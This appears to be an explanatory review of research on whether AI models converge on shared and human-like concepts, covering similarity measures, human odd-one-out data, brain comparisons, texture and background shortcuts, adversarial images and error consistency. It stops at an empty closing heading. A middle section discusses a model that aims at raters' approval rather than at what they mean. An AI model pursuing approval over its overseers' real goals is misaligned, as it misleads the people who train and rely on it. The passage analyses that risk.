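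Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.375. A larger model has a higher best score, 0.60, but one of its other layers has so many effective dimensions that the threshold rises to 0.45, and its calibrated score is only 0.27. If the layer that produced the 0.60 has a chance level of 0.20, calibrating at that layer alone would give 0.50, and the larger model would score higher than the small one.

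Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
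| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster, and the trend remained after calibration. When the researchers instead chose the middle or final layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family. Calibrating the maximum changed the trends for mutual nearest neighbours and debiased CKA by at most 0.06.

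This undermines the argument that global agreement vanishes, but it doesn't establish that global agreement grows. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data, and this includes the finding both sides accept, that larger models share more neighbours. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing representations. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the network reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours.

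*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate two differences that the earlier comparison mixed together. Mutual nearest neighbours looks at nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA looks at all items and uses distances. The paper introduces a measure that covers all items but ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects every item, then counts the links that both models share. After calibration, this overlap still grew with model capability. The trend faded when the lengths of the links also had to match, and the same happened with nearest neighbours when their distances had to match.

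They concluded that models also converge on global structure, if that structure concerns which items belong together. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but it is uncertain whether they match more often in larger models.

Shi and colleagues compared 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model on growing sets of captioned photographs. The median overlap between the two models' lists of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 in a set of 256 photographs to 0.0085 in a set of 16,384. Chance would give 0.039 and 0.0006, so the overlap was about twice the chance level in the small set and 14 times in the large one. The ten nearest of 256 photographs might all show dogs, while the ten nearest of 16,384 might all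 show a brown dog catching a frisbee. When the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable. The models seem to share broad groupings much more than fine ones.

Agreement also faded faster when the learners were less alike. Each doubling of the collection cut the overlap by about 33% for a vision model and a language model, 14% for two vision models, and under 1% for two copies of one language model trained from different random starts. This pattern fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis well, but it does not rule out natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require the learners to observe the same things, and the vision model and the language model did not, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

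### When untrained networks agree more

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if learning about the world makes models alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models from eight families, and to versions of the same models with random, untrained weights. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.864 between two untrained models and 0.612 between two trained models. Usama and Chang concluded that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

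Gröger and colleagues' objection applies to these scores because they are raw. The models' representations have more dimensions than there were problems, so chance could account for much of either score. Training can also change the effective number of dimensions, so the chance level may differ between the two groups. The gap between 0.864 and 0.612 therefore does not, by itself, show that untrained models share more. Shi and colleagues' objection does not apply, because these scores were not calibrated.

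Usama and Chang also measured mutual nearest neighbours, with *k* = 5. Untrained models scored 0.592 and trained models 0.435. The chance level is 5/799, or about 0.006, regardless of the models' width or training. Calibration would therefore barely change either score, so the objection does not explain this result.

The result also depends on which layers are compared, and it could have been the opposite at the middle layers. Among trained models, CKA reached 0.944 in the middle of the network. It averaged 0.875 over the layers before the point where a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 over the layers after it.

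Even if the order is right, it doesn't necessarily mean that training removes shared concepts. An untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, so two problems that share many words or the same format will tend to stay close together. Untrained models can therefore agree about surface resemblance. Training may replace part of this with groupings by meaning, on which models agree less completely. Shuffling the items cannot distinguish these two kinds of agreement, because it tests whether two models have anything in common, including surface resemblance. Comparing models on paraphrases or translations would be more informative, since an untrained network should have no way to match them to the originals.

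Comparing pictures with captions has a similar advantage. A caption has no surface features in common with the pixels of its photograph, so two untrained networks should show little agreement. The modest agreement between vision and language models is therefore better evidence of shared concepts than the much higher scores between language models given the same text.

Usama and Chang also compared how similar models were on hard and easy problems. Trained models had a CKA of 0.897 on problems that most of them failed and 0.830 on problems that most of them solved, and neighbour overlap showed the same order. In mathematics the order reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If models converged because they were all getting closer to the truth, they should agree most on problems they solve, but outside mathematics they agreed more on problems they failed.

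### Learners with the same upbringing

The convergence claim covers a wide variety of minds, but the models in these studies are a narrow sample. Nearly all are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and all learned by gradually adjusting their weights. The language models learned from overlapping collections of human writing. The vision models learned from photographs that people chose to take, and some also learned from captions or labels that people wrote. Their agreement shows that similar models trained on human data arrive at similar concepts, but it is much weaker evidence about which concepts a learner would form without that data.

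Human data can also make a concept useful when it would otherwise have no special standing. A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that if influential agents use an unnatural abstraction, it becomes important for predicting things far away, and Wentworth agreed. For example, people arrange their pay and savings around tax brackets, so a model of human text would predict badly without the concept, even though tax brackets don't correspond to any physical boundary. Two models that share the concept have both learned something real about people, but their agreement is not evidence that a mind without human data would form it.

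A stronger test would compare learners with less in common, such as a network trained only on sonar recordings and one trained on photographs of the same harbour. If the two grouped the boats similarly, the similarity would be less likely to come from the people who collected the data, though people would still have chosen the instruments and the harbour.

Agreement between models also does not settle what their shared representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone does not determine whether the state means "dog", with the horse as a mistake, or "dog or dimly lit horse". Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, which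 similarity scores do not measure.

The cow photographs raise the same difficulty. Two networks that both rely on grass to recognise cows could have nearly identical neighbours for every picture, and their high similarity score would hold up under any amount of shuffling. They would share a concept, but it would differ from that of a person who knows what a cow is.

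## Are the concepts that models learn the ones people use?

Testing whether a model uses the same concepts as people requires data from people. Much of that data comes from an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two.

### The odd-one-out task

The third object affects which properties people use to compare the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine instead. Each choice therefore gives evidence about those properties without asking people to name them.

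The standard collection, THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects, which make about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Some 12,000 people have judged 4.7 million of these, or 0.44%. To predict the rest, researchers give each object a list of weights, one for each dimension. No weight can be negative, and most are close to zero. The similarity *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that people pair *i* with *j* and leave out *k* is

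e<sup>*S*<sub>*ij*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*S*<sub>*ij*</sub></sup> + e<sup>*S*<sub>*ik*</sub></sup> + e<sup>*S*<sub>*jk*</sub></sup>).

A program adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. People name each dimension, such as "food-related" or "red", only afterwards, by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

Suppose there are just two dimensions, food and drink, and that tomato has weights of 1 and 0, milk and wine both have 1 and 1, and table has 0 and 0. Tomato and milk then have a similarity of 1, and people would pair them 58% of the time when the third object is a table. If the third object is wine instead, the weights for tomato and milk stay the same, but people would pair them only 21% of the time, because milk and wine have a similarity of 2.

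People often disagree about triplets, so even a perfect account of the average person would predict only about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

### What language models group together

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received a short written description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 in the human data, so the equal numbers are not a finding.

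Of these dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a lenient threshold, since at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The clearest matches were broad categories, such as animals, food, electronics and transport. ChatGPT had no dimensions for colour or shape. Gemini had some for shape, such as roundness, but none for red or black. Both models also split some categories that people's choices did not. ChatGPT, for example, had separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals, and for frozen treats and hot drinks, which people seem to compare mainly as food.

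The missing colours are easy to explain in ChatGPT's case, because a dictionary-style description of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. Other studies have also found that models trained only on text match people less well on sensory features. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models came close to people on features that don't involve the senses, did worse on sensory ones, and did worst on those that involve moving the body. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from text-only models predicted people's odd-one-out choices well above chance but differed from people's on visual dimensions.

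Du and colleagues inferred the dimensions from the models' answers, so their main result concerns behaviour. They also examined the internal representations of two open models. For Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, similarities inferred from its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones, but similarities taken directly from its image-processing part reached only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the corresponding correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. A model's answers can therefore be considerably more human-like than some of its internal representations.

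### What vision networks group together

Networks trained on photographs represent objects more by appearance and less by meaning than people do. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They had a program use the network's internal activity to pick the odd one out in 20 million sets of three images, then derived 70 dimensions from its choices and 68 from people's. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, sorted them into visual, semantic (concerned with meaning) and mixed. The human dimensions were mainly semantic, while VGG-16 and four other networks had a much larger share of visual or mixed ones. The bias was weaker but still present in CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.

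One of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to represent animals. The usual tools for interpreting networks, heatmaps of the image regions that mattered to a dimension and artificial pictures that pushed its value as high as possible, generally supported the names people had given the dimensions. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the animal dimension with its human counterpart, some animals scored very low on the network's version, while cages and wire mesh scored high. The network may use mesh as a cue for animals, much as the cow classifier used grass as a cue for cows. The tools had not exposed this problem because they show what a dimension responds to most strongly and can miss what else it responds to.

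The overall similarity between the network's arrangement of objects and the human one was 0.55. In many triplets, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions, so counting matching choices would overstate how much their concepts have in common.

### Robins, penguins and compact categories

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. They agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider the robin a better example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, with ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took internal representations of the items from more than 40 language models and used an algorithm to sort them into as many clusters as there were human categories.

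The models' agreement with human categories reached about 0.55 at their best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Two sets of word vectors from 2013 and 2014 did about as well as the recent models. Rough agreement with human categories therefore seems to require little more than statistics about which words appear near one another.

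The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the models' representations of words such as "robin" and "penguin" were to that of "bird", and compared these distances with people's typicality ratings. For most models the rank correlation was below 0.2. A model that does badly on this test might still answer correctly when asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird, because the test measures only representations.

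Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress categories more tightly than people do. Their score is the sum of two quantities. The first is how much information, in bits, an item's category gives about which item it is, and the second is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. Lower scores mean more compact categories, and the models' categories always scored lower than the human ones.

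Much of this result follows from the method. The *k*-means clustering algorithm tries to minimize the average squared distance within groups, which is one of the two quantities in the score. Suppose a model places robin at 0 on a line, penguin at 4, trout at 5 and salmon at 9. Sorting them into birds and fish gives an average squared distance of 4. Putting the robin alone and the other three together gives 3.5, which is better by the *k*-means measure. With the same number of groups, human categories can at best tie with the ideal clusters, whatever the model is like. The comparison confirms that people don't sort things by distance in the model's space. But because all the distances come from the model, it offers little evidence about how tightly packed categories are in human minds.

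### Comparing models with brains

Brain recordings let researchers compare models with people without relying on what people say or choose. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received captions for them. The researchers measured similarity with CKA, which compares how two systems relate the same items to one another. Models that did better on standard tests resembled the scans more, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models.

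The correlation of 0.89 is between a model's test results and its similarity to the brain scans, so it doesn't show that the best models match the brain closely. It could be just as high if similarity ranged only from 0.10 in the worst model to 0.12 in the best. Model size explains part of the correlation, since larger models tend to do better on tests. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a poster on the same study, the correlations fall to 0.54 and 0.31 after controlling for size. A model can also have a higher CKA by chance if its representations have more effective dimensions, as the comparisons between models showed.

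The study also followed a few models through training. Earlier similarity to the brain helped predict later performance in nine of ten cases, while earlier performance helped predict later similarity in three. The 2025 version suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Alignment between Brains and AI* more cautiously describes them as an early correlate of learning. The fact that similarity came first is weak evidence that it caused the later performance. The 2026 version also notes that the language results concern the meaning of what people saw, because the scans recorded responses to pictures.

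Most other studies use a "brain score", which measures how accurately a linear formula can predict brain activity from a model's internal activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of language models, 22 of which used such formulas. Several found that larger models score higher. But larger models also give the formula more numbers to predict from, which can itself raise the score. When one study controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to encounter, scored nearly as high as models trained on billions. Some resemblance to the brain's language regions remained after controlling for individual words and for skill at next-word prediction,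 so it is unlikely to be purely an artefact.

### When better vision models fit the brain less well

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that progress in computer vision has stopped making networks more brain-like. They use recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region that helps recognise objects. As networks improved to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, they also got better at predicting these neurons' responses, eventually explaining about half of the variation. Networks with higher accuracy than that predicted the responses less well. The same reversal appeared in a second set of recordings. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that classifies ImageNet pictures better than people do, fitted those neurons only as well as a network from 2019.

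This conflicts with the vision results of Shen and colleagues, who report that similarity to the brain kept rising as models approached the limits of the tests. The two groups used different data and measures. Scans of people average over many neurons, while the monkey recordings capture activity at a much finer scale. CKA compares whole arrangements of items, while a fitted formula can pick out whichever features improve the fit. A single correlation across 594 models could also stay positive if the trend reversed only among the best. Better networks may share more of the brain's broad groupings and fewer of its detailed features, but nobody has shown this by applying both methods to the same recordings.

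Neither method can establish that a network and a brain respond to the same thing. Suppose a brain region responds to faces and a unit in a network responds to hair. In a set of 100 photographs, 50 show faces, and hair appears in 48 of those 50 and in 2 of the other 50. The correlation between the region and the unit is then 0.92. Photographs of bald men and of wigs on stands would separate the two, but an ordinary collection contains few of either. A high correlation shows that the network carries information that varies with the brain's activity across the pictures tested. It doesn't show how either system obtains or uses that information, or that the match would hold for other pictures.

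Linsley and colleagues therefore also tested what the networks' decisions depend on. People highlighted the parts of a picture that help identify the object, and the researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network explained about half the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, partly because they used backgrounds and even watermarks. This comparison is closer to evidence about mechanism than a brain score is, because changing a pixel tests what a decision depends on.

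### Training human similarities into a network

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a vision network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it agreed with people's odd-one-out choices, whereas its training data and training objective did. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but misses that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

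The usual objective explains why. A classifier has to keep pictures with different labels apart, but nothing in its score requires a lizard to be closer to a dog than to a cabbage. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found a standard network that placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They corrected such arrangements in three steps:

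1. They took a large vision model as a teacher and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to the human choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were about each triplet. A penalty kept the transformation from scrambling what the teacher already knew about close neighbours.
2. They applied the teacher to ImageNet, sorted the pictures into broad clusters, and drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher supplied probabilities for the three possible pairings.
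3. They fine-tuned other networks to give the same probabilities, with a second penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The third step can use as many triplets as the researchers like, because the teacher stands in for the people.

To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often a network's choice matched the majority's. The last column shows how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of the others. Random choices would match 33% of the time.

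| Triplet | Networks before | Networks after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind and one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks were already good at distinguishing categories, which is what classifiers learn to do. They were weakest at comparing very different things, where one of them barely beat chance. After the training, they matched the majority more often than a typical individual does. They also became more uncertain about the triplets that people took longest to judge. On the broadest comparisons, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, though the training had used no response times.

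The new arrangement also improved generalisation. When the networks learned new categories from one labelled picture each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one network did 2.7 times as well on a set of pet pictures. All the networks improved on tests that use different subgroups of a category from those in training, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. On a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

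A single picture of a lizard helps a network learn the category "animal" much more if the network represents lizards as similar to dogs than if it represents them as similar to fruit. The experiment is unusually direct evidence that more human-like concepts can produce more human-like generalisation, because the researchers changed the concepts and then measured the effect. It also shows that training on human labels had left out something about human concepts that a modest set of direct comparisons could supply. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that people's judgements contain flaws and may vary between cultures, so a perfect match is not always desirable.

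### Having a concept and being guided by it

A model could have a human concept without acting on it in the way people would want. A fraudster, similarly, needs to understand trust very well. They can tell who trusts them, how far, and what would end that trust, but they have no wish to deserve it. In one simple case, the robot policy π₀.₅ linked an object's name to the right part of the image even while the arm reached for the object's usual place.

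Yudkowsky and Soares apply this distinction to advanced AI in another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer to whether human training data make an AI more likely to care about human concepts is "yes, but this doesn't help much". They compare the problem to getting monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors makes success astronomically more likely than asking for the complete works, but the monkeys still won't succeed.

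On their account, a model learns about words like "kindness" because this helps it predict text, while a messy mix of mechanisms left by training drives its behaviour. Those mechanisms may involve human concepts without leading the model to pursue what people mean by them. The balance between the mechanisms could also shift as a system becomes more capable or encounters very different circumstances. A drive that is only roughly right could still end badly for people, because few possible drives amount to caring in exactly the right way.

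The best reply is that the monkeys type at random, whereas training keeps whatever improves the score. With 27 keys, a monkey would need about 4 × 10²⁸ attempts on average to type a particular 20-character line. If an editor kept every correct letter, it would need about 540 keystrokes. Human data should help further, because training can then strengthen the influence of a concept the network already has instead of building one from nothing.

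Two of the vision studies support this reply, though neither was designed to answer Yudkowsky and Soares. Judgements about 1,854 objects were enough to change how networks classified thousands of other pictures. Linsley and colleagues describe training networks to base their decisions on the parts of a picture that people had highlighted. Those networks made decisions more like people's and predicted the monkey neurons' responses better, so the training had changed what guided their decisions.

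But correcting a model requires knowing what the right result is. In the vision studies, researchers could count how often a network agreed with people, and repeat the count on new photographs. Kindness has no comparable measure. Raters can score only the answers they see, and a model that aims at their approval will score the same as one that aims at kindness until a case arises where the two differ. The reply therefore weakens the claim that human data help little, but it does not show that training would hit the narrow target.

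Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could alter a language model's representation of kindness and check whether its actions change to match, much as others blocked routes inside π₀.₅. However, they could check this only in the situations they think to try.

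## When do image models rely on a cue instead of the object?

Researchers can find out fairly easily what guides an image model's decision by changing one part of a picture and seeing whether the answer changes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) filled the outline of a cat with the wrinkled skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled it an Indian elephant.

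### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and three other convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which find patterns by sliding small filters across an image. All four were trained on ImageNet. The test used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as cat, bottle or truck. Many of the pictures were hard to recognise, so the researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. These answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks.

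Texture may have been enough for the training task. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. To remove this shortcut, researchers repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the object's shape but made its surface uninformative. The small-patch network scored only 10% on the repainted images. A ResNet-50 trained on them relied on shape in 81% of the conflict pictures. It was also more robust to nearly every kind of distortion, though not to blur.

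Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict pictures also included colours and bits of contour, and covered the background as well as the object. The participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Their own test weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy is left. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of the same 800 pictures. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

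| | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 with basic training relies mainly on local shape, because its accuracy fell far more on images without local shape than on images without texture.

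A conflict picture shows which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different objects, while suppression shows how well it performs without one of them. Suppose a network can recognise a cat by either its fur or its ears, but goes by the fur when the two indicate different animals. It will look strongly biased towards texture in the first test, but in the second it will lose hardly any accuracy when the fur is smoothed, because it can still use the ears.

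The suppression test also removes more shape than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the loss of shape.

The 2018 finding still holds in a narrower form. When texture and shape conflicted, the ImageNet networks of that time mostly classified images by texture, while people used shape. It doesn't follow that the networks needed texture, or that the preference is built into convolutional networks. In both studies, changing only the training made ResNet-50 behave much more like people. Relying on texture isn't always a fault. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended on it much more, which is reasonable when the categories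 include fields and residential areas.

### Backgrounds and hospital equipment

The cows on grass were an invented example, but wildlife researchers have run into the same problem. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected pictures from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Each camera takes all its pictures against the same background. Networks trained on pictures from a handful of the locations did poorly on pictures from the others, especially at naming the animal.

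DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays with and without the disease came largely from different sources, and the networks had learned to use differences between those sources, such as the markers that technicians place to show left and right. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

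A classifier can also learn to detect a disease's treatment instead of the disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. It will then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using 1,152 training X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They then tested the classifier on all four combinations: both a collapsed lung and a drain, either one alone, and neither. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 33.3%, below the 50% expected by chance. After training on balanced data, the same classifier's worst-combination accuracy was 56.0%. These figures are rough because each combination had only 25 test patients.

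### Medical answers without the image

Many newer models receive a written question along with the image, and the question can also contain shortcuts. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six standard tests, three of them medical, but left out the images and videos without telling the models. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual scores, and they often described the missing image in detail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when it hadn't been told, on all three tests they tried.

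These percentages overstate the role of shortcuts, because they include lucky guesses. One of the medical tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. For a model that scores 70% with the images, that is 71% of its score.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of a microscopy test, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% on the full test to 15.4% on the remaining questions. Each question has up to five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. A score below that suggests the filter kept many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which makes 15.4% a poor estimate of how well the model reads microscope images.

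The same researchers also fine-tuned a small language model that cannot process images on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists, who could see the X-rays, by more than 10% on average. A high score on that test therefore does not show that a model can read an X-ray.

It is harder to tell whether a model has used an image it was given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, and tests whether the model's internal activity can be used to identify answers that did not depend on the image.

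A clinical trial avoids the problem of badly written questions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

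The trial measured cancers found in real patients, so whatever the AI relied on was useful in those clinics. It may still have used cues that radiologists don't, and some of those could be sound. Others might depend on local equipment, and we would need a trial elsewhere to find out.

### Changes that people cannot see

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Such tiny changes can have large effects because there are so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each lies between 0 and 1, and that a network's score for "toaster" is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

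150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015. An attacker who knows a real network's weights can find the best direction to change each pixel in much the same way, even though the network is not a simple sum.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations exploit real patterns, which predict the label well in ordinary photographs but which people don't use. Many researchers had regarded this weakness as a kind of malfunction. To test their explanation, they altered each training picture until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then gave it that category as its new label. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested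 it on normal photographs with correct labels. It was right about 63% of the time, where guessing among the ten categories would score 10%.

The new network could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must have contained information about what real cats look like. This explains why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns from similar data. It doesn't show that every adversarial change works this way. On this account, a fooled network has made no mistake by the standard of its training.

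### Failing on the same pictures

People used to be clearly more accurate than machines at recognizing distorted pictures, but that had begun to change by 2021. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. Training on more pictures helped more than any change of architecture.

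Equal accuracy can hide different mistakes, so the researchers also measured error consistency. If a person is right with probability *p* and a model with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share *e* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the pictures. If they actually agree in this sense on a share *o*, the error consistency is

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

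The score κ is 1 if a person and a model fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose each gets 20 of 100 pictures wrong. By chance, they would share about four errors and agree on about 68 pictures. If they share ten errors, they agree on 80 pictures, and κ is 0.375.

In 2021 a large gap remained between models and people on this measure. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five of the 17 image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the 12 where models had overtaken people. Models tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, even when their architectures differed. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same shortcuts from similar data.

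Tests of this kind soon go out of date because newer models learn from web pictures that already include plenty of blur and noise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six distortions that are rare even online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The study compared 19 people with a large set of models. On three distortions, the best model performed about as well as the best person, although people still did better at the strongest setting of one of them. On the other three, including the stickers, the best model was far ahead. Error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4 across models, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the new models succeed by using strategies that people don't use.

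That conclusion is less certain because the highest possible κ falls as models become more accurate than people, whatever strategy the models use. For example, a model that makes no errors agrees with a person on exactly the pictures that the person gets right. Chance predicts the same amount of agreement, so κ is 0.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason for the gap in the 2021 tests. People saw those pictures for only 0.2 seconds, too briefly for the eye and the first stages of visual processing to pass on much fine detail, while the models received every pixel. Blurring the test pictures for a version of CLIP, without retraining it, raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. The average between two people is 0.43. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to the human average of 72%.

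More than half of that model's gap therefore disappeared once it received roughly the same input as the human visual system. Some of the gap that had looked like a different strategy came from the model getting a sharper picture than people did. This explanation fits LAION-C less well, because people there had 2.5 seconds to look.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data after sorting the distortions by how much harder they made the task for people. Models trained on images and language were the most consistently similar to people, but overall no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. However, when a model and a person both got a mildly distorted picture wrong, several models gave the same wrong answer as the person almost as often as a second person would.

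### Training a network out of its shortcuts

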